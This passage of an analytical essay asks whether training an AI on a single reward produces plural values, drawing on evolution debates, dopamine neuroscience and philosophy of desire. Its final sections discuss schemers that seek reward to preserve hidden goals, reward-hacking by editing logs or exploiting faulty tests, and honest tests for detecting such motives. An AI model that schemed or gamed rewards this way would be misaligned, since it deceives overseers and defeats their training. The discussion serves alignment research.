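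Pope gave rough weights to the evidence on how training signals relate to values, with 60% for human learning, 4% for evolution and 36% for everything else, including economics and machine learning results. In a later note, Pope reported shifting "quite a lot" towards machine learning results.

The equation is plausible, but nobody knows the reward circuitry in full. Until somebody does, the history of selection remains useful evidence about which rewards to look for. The equation is also consistent with the claim that one measure can yield many motives, since selection on fitness shaped the rewards and the rewards shaped the values. Pope adds that there were two steps, and the variety could have arisen at either.

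Pope's other argument is about why fitness itself never became a value. Our ancestors had no concept of it, so they couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection can only act on differences. The Price equation, a standard formula for selection, makes this exact. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average over one generation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

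where *z* is the strength of the trait in each person, *w* is that person's number of offspring and $\bar{w}$ is the average number. If *z* is how much a person values inclusive fitness, it was zero for everybody. The covariance was then zero too, however strong selection was.

This explains why people don't want fitness itself, but not why they want so many other things. Our ancestors did have concepts of children and grandchildren, and some presumably wanted grandchildren more than others did. One participant in the debate suggests that selection could have given people a desire for surviving grandchildren, and to some degree has. Such a desire would have tracked fitness quite well, yet it didn't replace the desires for food, friendship and other things. Explaining that requires something like Yudkowsky's argument that animals had many separate rewards long before any of them could plan.

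### Ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further and rejects the usual comparison, in which selection trained humans in the ancestral environment and they then went wrong in the modern one. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, after which its earlier good behaviour breaks down. Pope argues that nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment, because each person learns from birth. A forager and an office worker are therefore products of two different training runs. On this view, a modern child likes ice cream because the child has eaten it and found it rewarding, not because of an ancestral lesson that no longer applies.

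Pope is right that this makes humans a poor example of a single trained system failing in a new environment. But the forager and the office worker each have many motives, so the objection does not apply to the variety of human motives.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* questions whether Pope's account is reassuring. If values depend so heavily on the details of each training run, developers who keep training stronger systems on new data should expect new values. The reply also disputes the claim that evolution provides "no evidence", since people would have taken it as good news about AI if humans had turned out to pursue fitness consciously, so the opposite result must be at least some evidence for concern. A defender of Pope answered that selection is such a weak way to instil goals that its failure is unsurprising.

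Both points can be right, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that selecting or training for something usually produces an agent that wants it. Suppose also that humans had a 20% chance of wanting fitness if this hypothesis is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Finding that humans want fitness would have raised the hypothesis's probability to 91%. Finding that they don't lowers it only to 45%, so selection's failure to make humans want fitness is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

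Much of Pope's essay is about abilities rather than values. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The essay argues that human abilities grew rapidly once culture began to preserve learning that had previously died with each generation, and that AI training does not lose learning in a comparable way. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a second response, calls part of this evolutionary history misleading. This disagreement matters for how suddenly AI might become dangerous, but has little to do with how many things it will want.

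### Whether selection had one target

Kaj Sotala's challenge bears more directly on plural values, because he denies that selection had a single target. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines breeding moths to be lighter. In a population of 100 moths, 60% of the colour genes are the light variant. The breeder lets all 36 light moths reproduce, along with three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. The light variant's share rises to 67.5% in the next generation. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark variant a fitness of 32.5.

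This breeder was selecting for light moths, and the two fitness figures measure how strongly. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Sotala thinks natural selection likewise selects for particular traits. In England it favoured light moths until factory soot blackened the cities, then dark moths, then light ones again when the air cleared. In humans it favoured care for offspring, sexual jealousy in some circumstances and much else, and people still want these things. Sotala concludes that a developer who keeps the criterion constant should be more likely to get an AI that simply does what it was selected for.

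If so, human evolution is a case of many targets producing many motives, and it says little about training on one.

Critics answer that the birds selected moths differently from the breeder. The breeder chose a colour and made survival depend on it, whereas in the wild the surroundings determined which colour was favoured. Moths of either colour spread whenever that colour helped them survive and reproduce, so selection for survival and reproduction stayed constant while the favoured colour changed. Another critic gives the example of an animal population that moves between cold and warm regions. It is selected for long fur and then for short fur, but throughout it is also selected for the rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short". Fitness amounts to an enormous rule of this kind, too complicated for any animal to follow by thinking about it.

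Sotala replied with the example of bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. Making both is an advantage while other bacteria are vulnerable, stops being one once all the survivors are immune, and becomes one again after the bacteria have stopped making the antidote to save energy. Sotala compares this to rewarding a Go program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. The critics instead compare it to a Go program that is always rewarded for winning but whose best tactics change with its opponents.

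Whichever description is better, it fits reinforcement learning too. The office robot's training favoured picking up cans when a can was in view and charging when the battery was low. One could say that training selected for these two behaviours and that the return only measured how strongly, which is exactly the return's role in the policy-gradient formula. So Sotala's distinction doesn't separate evolution from training on a scalar reward, but it does suggest that evolution is more like training on thousands of varied tasks than training on a single game, where the same few behaviours are rewarded throughout.

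Sotala also disputes the standard example, contraception. People have always had ways to limit their families, including infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have had smaller families than farmers. Besides wanting sex, people want to have children and look after them, and they weigh these desires against others. On this view, people who choose not to have children are acting on the mixture of motives that selection gave them.

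That defence of human motives as stable presupposes that there are many. The remaining disagreement is about behaviour. A critic pointed out that an old motive can lead to entirely new actions when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could try to eradicate a disease. Then people wiped out smallpox, driven by the ancient motives of curiosity, altruism and fear of death. An AI could likewise keep the motives it had in training and still do things its developers never imagined.

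### Success by evolution's own measure

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that humans are an evolutionary success, putting the number of copies of human genes at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence regularly led brains to stop promoting reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that stopped breeding, and we don't. A later clarification, *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, defines "success" as merely the absence of failure, with extinction as the clearest failure.

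The usual reply is that selection favours gene variants that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they make the population larger. Suppose a variant gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads, by 30% once all have it. It will still spread. If each individual originally left one descendant on average, each will eventually leave 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, and the population will shrink. Sotala cites a milder case from a textbook, in which bushes that grow trunks can shade out their neighbours, but the resulting forest produces less fruit than the bushes did.

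Cannell answers that a variant that drives its species to extinction is not a success, and that selection also acts between groups and species. The critics agree that selection acts at those levels, but think most of it happens within a species.

This argument about scoring can't show what people want, because a species can be numerous whether its members care about their genes or about many other things. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asks the reader to consider being killed and replaced by something that uses the same atoms to spread the reader's genes as efficiently as possible, an offer that someone who wanted only fitness would accept at once.

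Cannell suggests that a few people consciously aim at something like fitness, and mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines, but doesn't claim that most people would. Cannell says that making humans pursue only fitness would probably have been a bad design, and that selection instead built in many layers, so that some keep working when others fail. In arguing for optimism, Cannell therefore assumes that selection on one measure produced many motives, and treats this as part of why humans have done so well.

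### The debate after the book

The 2025 book revived these arguments. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares offer too little empirical evidence, and that one chapter contains "effectively zero empirical research". *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) makes a similar complaint by comparing the argument to estimating war casualties. Someone who knows only that most wars kill fewer than a million people can use this to guess about a future war, but it would be absurd to use it to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, because there are reports from the war itself. Likewise, the paper argues, evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but there are now trained models to study.

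The essay also objects that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have failed to meet them. A commenter replied that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, has no goals either. Developers do have intentions, and it makes little sense to call an outcome a failure unless somebody intended a different one. But an agent can want something other than what a process selected for, whether or not anyone intended anything.

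Another objection is that people may care about fitness more than the comparison implies. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes a passage that describes people as caring about "proxies, like friendship and love and family and children", and not about genes as such. The essay argues that passing on one's traits *is* passing on one's genes in the sense that matters for selection. If extra copies of DNA were enough, animals would fill their cells with them, which would be easy and would do nothing for their descendants. Most people want there to be future people like themselves. If that counts as wanting fitness, then fitness is one of several things people want, alongside friendship and love.

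The essay accepts the weak conclusion that a process can produce an agent whose goals don't best serve what the process selects for, but it rejects predictions about AI that go beyond this. Another commenter thought the weak conclusion didn't need evolution, since we can know that a complicated system achieves a low loss without knowing how. That is correct, whether the system has one motive or several. Evolution adds an actual case of a system that appears to have several.

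### Genes as the designer's code

How much that case shows about a single reward depends on which part of evolution corresponds to training. Steven Byrnes had questioned the usual answer before Pope did. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, considers a program that learns to play Pac-Man and proposes a different set of correspondences:

| In humans | In the usual comparison | In Byrnes's comparison |
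|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers designing the program |
| Genome | The trained model | The program's code, including its reward function |
| A lifetime of learning | The trained model in use | Training |

Byrnes argues that people write learning algorithms themselves. They may use an automated search to adjust a few settings, but they don't use one to invent the whole algorithm, the way natural selection produced the brain's.

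Byrnes (2025) tells this as a story in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible innate drives, including an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, and then goes away until 2025.

When Ev returns, she finds that some people care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter, some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and some satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Sotala could tell her that the drives she gave people all still work, and Cannell could point out that there are eight billion humans. Byrnes grants both points. We can't say whether Ev should be pleased, because she is fictional and many different aims would have led her to the same design.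 But she would certainly be surprised by how people behave, and AI developers might be similarly surprised by their systems.

One objection is that Ev wasn't very clever, and a careful designer would have foreseen the trouble with sweets. Byrnes replies that such trouble is easier to see in hindsight, especially when the creatures can invent things their designer never thought of. He gives more weight to the objection that Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems and intervene. Like the argument between Doomimir and Simplicia, this dispute is about whether designers can predict and control what they create, and therefore about how dangerous it might be.

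The story matters for plural values mainly because Ev has one aim but installs many drives. She resembles the designers in Singh and colleagues' simulations, who cared only about how often an agent ate but did better by also penalising thirst. A developer who trains an AI on one reward isn't doing the same thing. Under Byrnes's comparison, then, evolution shows that a designer with a single aim may have good reason to choose several rewards, but not that a learner given a single reward will develop several values.

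Evidence for that would have to come from what happens within a lifetime, and some of Ev's surprises do. She gave people no drive concerning Jupiter, so those who care about its position must have learned to. This is an extra ultimate motive only if they care about Jupiter for its own sake, and not just for the company or comfort that astrology brings them.

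## Whether the human brain learns from a single number

If each innate human drive trains the brain separately, we should expect people to want several things, and their example is not evidence about a learner that receives one number. This objection matters most to shard theorists, who assume that simple innate circuits supply a person's rewards, and especially to Pope, who treats human learning as the best evidence about how training shapes values.

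Having many drives does not, however, mean that a brain learns from more than one number. The office robot's reward depends on both cans and its battery, but its learning rule receives only the total. A brain could likewise add up the outputs of its circuits for sugar, warmth and smiles and learn from the sum, which would make it a scalar learner however many things reward it. A brain that kept the outputs separate, so that sugar trained one set of predictions and smiles trained another, would be more like several scalar learners in one body.

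Evidence that the brain compares options on a single scale when choosing is not by itself evidence that it learns from a single number. A person's brain could learn about food and company separately, then put both on one scale to choose between dinner at home and a party.

### The reward prediction error

The main evidence for a single number in learning concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that short bursts of activity in these neurons signal a *reward prediction error*:

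$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the return the learner expected in its previous situation, *V*(*s*′) is the return it expects now, and γ is the discount factor. The error δ is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to *V*(*s*) so that its next prediction is closer.

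In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) uses the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, γ is 1, and the mouse corrects half of each error. On the first trial the mouse expects nothing, so δ is 1 when the cheese arrives, and the value of the sound rises to 0.5. On the second trial δ is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the cheese produces almost no error. The sound now produces an error of about 1, because the mouse couldn't predict it and it raises the mouse's expectations from 0 to about 1. If the cheese doesn't come after the sound, δ is about −1.

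The firing of dopamine neurons roughly tracks reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In the recordings summarised in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the neurons fire more than usual when a reward exceeds expectations, at their usual rate when the animal fully expected the reward, and less when an expected reward is missing.

The anatomy is also consistent with learning from a single number. One dopamine neuron can branch through about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, where much of this learning takes place, and the dopamine spreads further after its release, so it would be hard to send each connection its own signal. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes the prediction error response as stereotyped, varying between neurons in only one scalar parameter.

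Animal behaviour also gives some support to this idea. Suppose an animal has learned to expect an unpleasant event after a tone. If the tone and a light then come before a different but about equally unpleasant event, the animal tends to learn less about the light than it otherwise would. To that extent, its brain seems to treat the two events as interchangeable, as it would if it learned from a single error signal.

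### A common currency for choice

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices offered in varying amounts. A monkey's choices reveal its exchange rate between two juices. For instance, it might be indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice.

*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of neurons identified in such experiments. *Offer value* cells encode the value of one of the juices on offer, *chosen juice* cells encode which juice the monkey picks, and *chosen value* cells encode how much its pick is worth. A chosen value cell should therefore respond equally to one drop of grape juice and three of apple. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found matching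 groups in mice. When they switched off the area, the mice's exchange rates changed erratically, which suggests that the area contributes to the choice and doesn't merely reflect it.

Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher found something similar in people, in whom a nearby region tracks the value of both money and food. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which criticizes the idea of a common currency, reports that part of this region also tracks the rate at which people trade money for looking at attractive faces.

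Overlapping activity doesn't prove there is a common scale. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that a region might respond to how important something is rather than how good it is. Studies that use only rewards can't separate the two because they usually rise together, whereas a large fine is bad but as important as a large prize. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, rule out another possibility, that the signals are specific to one sense. A program trained on brain activity recorded while people looked at lotteries could also decode the value of lotteries that people only heard about.

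Chandra Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds a theoretical argument that comparing goods without a common scale would require a brain to store and update many more numbers. Twenty kinds of goods form 190 pairs, so a brain that stored a separate exchange rate for each pair would need 190 numbers, and would have to revise 19 of them whenever one food stopped being nourishing. With a common scale, it would need only 20 numbers.

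Most of this evidence is about choosing rather than learning. A common currency at the moment of choice is compatible with separate learning signals. The modular agents described below, for example, learn about each need separately but add their estimates on one scale when they act. An agent can also learn from a single signal without using a common currency to choose. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv object that a learner trained by policy gradients never has to calculate what its options are worth. After learning to play rock, paper, scissors, it just chooses each move a third of the time. Sripada answers that this learner used a common currency *during learning*, because the return determined the size and direction of every change to its policy. That is correct, and it is enough for the argument for plural values, which is about learners trained on one number, whether or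 not they use that number when they act.

### Dopamine neurons that differ

Since about 2010, experimenters have found more variety among dopamine neurons than the simple theory allows. In one experiment, mice ran down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and received water if they turned towards the side with more towers. Among 303 dopamine neurons recorded in 20 mice, some responded during the run to the mouse's position, some to the direction it was facing, and some to towers on one side. But most of the neurons responded alike when the water came.

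A *feature-specific* model accounts for both findings while keeping a single reward. It splits the prediction of reward into *N* parts, each based on a different feature of the situation, and gives each part its own error:

$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)$$

The errors signaled by the separate groups of neurons add up to the ordinary δ. For example, a reward prediction might have two parts, one based on position and one on left-hand towers, with γ equal to 1. If a new tower on the left raises the tower part from 0.2 to 0.4 while the position part stays at 0.3, the tower neurons signal an error of 0.2 and the position neurons signal none. If a reward of 1 then ends the trial, half of it counts toward each group's error. The tower neurons signal 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the position neurons signal 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The total is 0.3, which equals a single learner's error of 1 −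 0.7. If the dopamine from both groups mixes in the striatum, the brain learns as it would from a single δ.

The model also predicts that neurons that respond to towers will respond more to a tower that makes reward more likely than to one that makes it less likely, and the recordings from the mice matched this prediction. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses in one group of dopamine neurons that also fit the model, although these responses might come from a different visual pathway.

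These mice received only water as a reward, though, so the uniform response can't show that the same neurons would respond uniformly to water, food and company. The objection about plural rewards depends on whether they would.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain does keep kinds of reward apart. In their model, each kind has its own prediction error and trains its own values, and the animal combines these according to its current needs:

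$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

where *m*ᵢ is how much the animal currently needs reward *i*. If the needs never change, the result is the same as for a single learner. The two differ when needs do change, as in an experiment with rats that had learned that one lever came with sugary juice and another with disgustingly salty water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state of salt deprivation that they had never experienced, and the rats immediately approached the salt lever.

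Suppose the lever predicts one unit of salt, which normally has a weight of −1. The lever is then worth −1. If salt deprivation changes the weight to 2, the lever's value immediately becomes 2. A learner that had stored only the −1 would have to taste the salt again before changing its estimate. A rat might also revalue the lever by planning ahead. Millidge and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because researchers think such planning depends on the cortex, and fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

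To test the model, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, made while it saw pictures indicating how much juice or banana it would receive. All 19 neurons responded to value, but the responses of 7 also depended on the type of reward. At the threshold used, about one such neuron would be expected by chance, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced as many as seven. One neuron fired less than usual after the picture for a large piece of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of information about food and drink.

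This sample is small and doesn't distinguish between the two models. The neurons were responding to pictures, and the feature-specific model also allows different neurons to respond to different predictive features, which could include whether a picture predicts a drink. A better test would deliver unexpected food and unexpected drink of equal value and compare the responses to the rewards themselves. Millidge and colleagues do cite other work in which separate dopamine neurons in mammals preferred food or water, and separate neurons in insects responded to sugar, water and courtship.

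Other findings show that dopamine carries more than value, but they don't show that motives have separate teaching signals. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* reports that in rats and humans, dopamine neurons also respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of equal value, where a pure value error would be zero. The extra signal may teach the animal what will happen rather than how much to want it, much as self-supervised learning does in shard theory. Dopamine neurons branch widely, but the simulation in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* shows that they could in principle still deliver many separate errors.

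Millidge and colleagues' formula has the same form as the bidding formula for shards, with bodily need in place of context. This is a problem for anyone who cites the human brain as an example of scalar training, because the neuroscience model that most resembles a set of shards gets its separate parts from separate reward signals.

### One learner or one for each need

Simulations suggest why evolution might have favoured separate learners. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues placed agents on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5 and fell slightly at every step. Its task was to raise each level to about 5 and keep it there by visiting the matching resource. It could see only its own levels and the squares around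 it.

One type of agent was a single Q-learner that received one reward for reducing a combined measure of need. The other had four Q-learners, each rewarded for reducing one need. This modular agent added the four learners' estimates for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. Both types had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single learner did well only if it first spent thousands of steps moving largely at random. The modular agent needed almost no random movement to match or beat it. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the separate learners help one another explore, because when thirst drives the agent to the water, the learner responsible for food also sees a new part of the grid. The single learner also overshot its targets at first and took longer to settle.

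Halfway through some runs, the experimenters fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner's levels drifted and didn't clearly recover. The longer version of this work, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better in changing environments and as the number of needs grew.

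Part of the single learner's trouble may come from how the 2022 experiment combined the needs. It didn't use a plain sum. If *d*ᵢ is the distance of level *i* from its target, the combined need was

$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

while each separate learner's need was just $d_i^2$. When the other levels are on target, one unit of food for an agent that is one unit short earns a reward of 1 under either scheme. Fixing a level at 20 puts it 15 above its target, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. The same unit of food then earns the single learner √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, while the separate food learner still earns 1. If the reward kept following this formula, fixing the level removed nearly all of the single learner's incentive to look after its other needs. A single learner with a plain sum of the four squared distances would be a fairer comparison.

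Even a fair comparison could show only that separate learners are useful, not that brains have them. The modular agent's designers also gave it several goals, so it can't show that scalar training produces them.

### What a mind trained by reward ultimately wants

Philosophers have used this picture of learning to support both pluralism and monism. The theory in Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) supports pluralism. In this theory, to desire something intrinsically is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it as true helps to drive the brain's reward learning. If the news that his daughter is safe has this effect on a man, he wants her safety for its own sake. He needn't want the learning signal or any pleasure that comes with it. A person has as many intrinsic desires as there are things their brain treats as rewards, even if those things all contribute to a single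 number.

Schroeder's theory supports the scalar argument less than it first appears to, because it places the variety in what counts as a reward, while the argument needs variety in what a learner acquires. The theory also seems to imply that the office robot has no intrinsic desires once its training stops, since nothing drives further learning, even though the robot still goes after cans.

Sripada's position is pluralist in a weaker way. In 2025 Sripada defended *valuationism*, which de Font-Reaulx summarises as the claim that minds steer behaviour with simple representations of expected value that don't depend on concepts. In the 2026 paper, an agent has many intrinsic aims, such as nourishment and safety, each weighted by importance. This is the weighted sum of weak plurality. But Sripada distinguishes a scale that the brain physically uses from the consistent ranking that economists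 assume, partly to allow for people whose preferences shift with irrelevant features of a situation. A brain can therefore use a common scale and still trade its aims off at rates that vary with context, as strong plurality requires.

De Font-Reaulx argues for a kind of monism. The talk begins with a puzzle about reward, which has to be simple enough for innate circuits to supply but is also supposed to be what a person ultimately aims at. If reward is just the innate signal, then science and love are only means of triggering it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that did the same. If reward is instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how people acquire those goals. De Font-Reaulx thinks that learning them would already require a target to learn towards.

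The proposed solution, *evidentialism*, is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity called *basic value*, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. On this view, the mind tries to estimate and maximise basic value, not the signal. Pressing the button to produce a reward signal would be like creating an optical illusion for oneself. A person can also revise an estimate by reasoning, for instance by wanting a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. All motivation then has the single aim of tracking expected basic value.

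Someone who accepts Turner's account of training can deny that acquiring a new goal requires an earlier one, because the policy gradient formula changes a learner whether or not the learner has a target. De Font-Reaulx's monism is also thin, because basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation, and it could attach to friendship, chess and holiness alike. The monism still predicts that if a man learned he had come to love a song only because someone secretly drugged him whenever it played, he should discount those experiences as evidence and love the song less. Pluralists needn't agree, because if he now values the song for itself, his love might survive the discovery.

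*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) describes a model in which food, pain, admiration and other innate rewards and punishments feed a single variable, and the brain picks whichever general purpose earns the most reward across all contexts. In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury. If he spends equal time on the battlefield, in the palace and in the public square, conquest has an average chance of reward of 0.73, against 0.37 for each of the others. He therefore pursues conquest everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would do better (0.6 against 0.4). He also comes to want conquest for its own sake and no longer as a way to get admiration. A single reward can therefore produce an ultimate motive other than reward, but still leave that one motive governing everything else. Rigoli allows for versions of the model in which the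 current context has more influence.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some values appear in how a person divides up the options, not in rewards or predictions of reward. In one example, Masha has given up her religion but still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?" when she plans lunch, and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that she still values parts of her old life. This is one way earlier learning can keep steering someone after their stated values have changed, even if a sceptic might call it a leftover habit.

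### What follows for scalar training

If the brain adds up its rewards before learning from them, people are scalar learners. Their learning rule receives the same signal from sugar as from an equally rewarding smile. The difference between a love of sweets and a love of friends must then come from the situations in which the rewards arrived and the thoughts active at the time, as in the argument for plural values. People would still be a better example for some kinds of training than for others. Sugar and smiles turn up in different situations, whereas a programming model rewarded only for passing tests is trained on far less variety.

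If food, drink and company each train the brain through a separate signal, people would probably have several values regardless of what scalar training does, so humans would be much weaker evidence that a single signal can produce plural values. They would still be some evidence, because people seem to care about more things than innate circuits could each reward separately. For example, if a woman loves both chess and astrology for their own sake because each once won her the approval of friends, then a single signal has produced two values.

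The recordings so far suggest something between these extremes, with a value signal that most dopamine neurons share and some sensitivity to the type of reward. They support weak plurality more than strong. For example, offer value cells in monkeys become less sensitive when the range of amounts on offer widens. This could easily distort the monkey's choices, but *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that its preferences stay the same. Exchange rates between rewards do change as an animal gets full of one of them. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that monkeys' choices and their neurons' value signals both followed such changes. But a single ranking can allow for fullness, just as the hiker's ranking allowed for thirst.

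## Whether varied training makes reward itself the goal

The last claim in the argument for plural values is that a learner's values don't merge into one as it trains further. Training on many different tasks gives a reason to doubt this. Turner noted that every task can strengthen thoughts about reward, while a narrow motive gains strength only from its own task. A learner trained on enough tasks might therefore come to pursue reward everywhere and rely little on its narrower motives.

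The office robot shows how this could happen. As before, it has a weight for each context (*c*₁ for picking up a can and *c*₂ for driving to the charger) and a shared weight *w*, which now adds to the logit of the rewarded action in every context.

After the first can, *w* and *c*₁ are both 0.5, and the probability of driving to the charger is already 0.62. If the robot then drives there, the update adds 0.38 to *c*₂ and 0.38 to *w*. After one rewarded action in each context, the weights are

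$$w = 0.88, \qquad c_1 = 0.50, \qquad c_2 = 0.38$$

In a third context the robot has never seen, it takes the rewarded action with probability 0.71, compared with 0.50 without the shared weight.

The imbalance grows as contexts accumulate. After one rewarded action in each of ten contexts, *w* is 2.26, while the tenth context's own weight is 0.10. By the time the robot reaches the tenth context, it already chooses the right action about 90% of the time, so the reward there adds little to that context's own weight.

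The narrow weights don't go away, though. *c*₁ is still 0.50 after the tenth context, so the robot has gained a general motive alongside its narrow ones. Something else would have to shrink the narrow weights, such as tasks in which acting on them reduces reward.

*w* also doesn't have to be a desire for reward. To favour the rewarded action in a new context, the robot must be able to tell which action that is. It could guess what its trainers are scoring, but it could also follow written instructions or do what the people in the office seem to want. Training can separate these motives only where they lead to different actions. In the earlier example of 100 programming tasks, following the instructions and guessing what the tests accept earn the same reward on 95 tasks, and guessing earns more only on the 5 with faulty tests.

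### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general method for working out which motives training favours. It diagrams causes and effects for a programming agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that rates the agent's work. The agent's actions affect the test results and the score, and therefore the reward. The reward determines how much influence the motives behind those actions will have in the finished model, and that influence has further effects on the world.

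A motive is *fit* if an agent that pursued it competently would also increase that motive's influence. As Mallen and Shlegeris put it, "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants to raise the reward recorded in its log files. If it can't edit the files, its best option is to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit them, it may do that instead. The edit doesn't change the reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

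Three kinds of motive come out as highly fit:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in the finished model for its own sake, or want something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers belong to this group.
- *Schemers* want something that such influence would help to bring about, such as a future with as many paperclips as possible. They pursue reward so that their goal survives training.
- *Kludges of motives* combine narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together earn high reward although none would do so alone.

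A kludge is a learner with several context-bound values. If its motives have the right weights, it can be hard to distinguish from a reward-seeker during training. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed plus a style score between 0 and 1. One program passes 80% of the tests and scores 0.9 for style, for a total of 1.7. Another passes every test and scores 0.6 for style, for a total of 1.6. A kludge that weights tests and style equally chooses the first program, as a reward-seeker would. A kludge that gives tests twice as much weight as style rates the programs 2.5 and 2.6, so it chooses the second and gets 0.1 less reward. Training can correct this kind of error by adjusting those weights.

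A kludge has more trouble with a new kind of task. Suppose the next task rewards only how fast the program runs. The kludge has no motive to make programs fast, but a reward-seeker that works out what the task measures will write a fast one. So each time the learner knows what would earn reward but has no narrow motive to do it, training strengthens the general motive to seek reward. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this a key reason to doubt that highly piecemeal motives will result. They compare it to how language models learn from text. Training on a passage strengthens both the model's memory of that passage and the general patterns that would have predicted it, but many other passages strengthen the general patterns too.

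The comparison assumes that new kinds of reward keep appearing. Mallen and Shlegeris think it quite plausible that developers use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motive for each would be enough. So the number of different things that earn reward matters, not the number of tasks. If a model trained on a million programming problems, all with reliable tests, already wanted to pass tests, it would gain nothing more from wanting reward.

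A single general motive, such as seeking reward, may take fewer parameters to represent than a kludge of many narrow ones. The kludge can act faster, though, because it doesn't need to work out what the grader will reward. A reward-seeker could also rely on fast habits in familiar tasks, but it would have to recognise when to override them.

Training also stops well short of the policy that would earn the most reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying certain ways of cheating that would have earned reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. A model might therefore still end up with plural values, mainly a motive to follow instructions, plus a few unintended motives that take over where instructions and reward conflict.

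Developers also select among models after training. They can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then train the tendency away, whereas a model that wants to keep its influence refuses. Inspection can also expose some kludges. With this further selection, the motive that earns the most reward in training may no longer be the one most likely to survive.

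One can find a kludge of motives to match any behaviour, just as one can choose a utility function afterwards, so calling a model a kludge predicts nothing until someone specifies its motives. The method also gives little weight to the order of events. A model caught cheating early may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward, however fit the motive behind it.

### A race between two ways of earning reward

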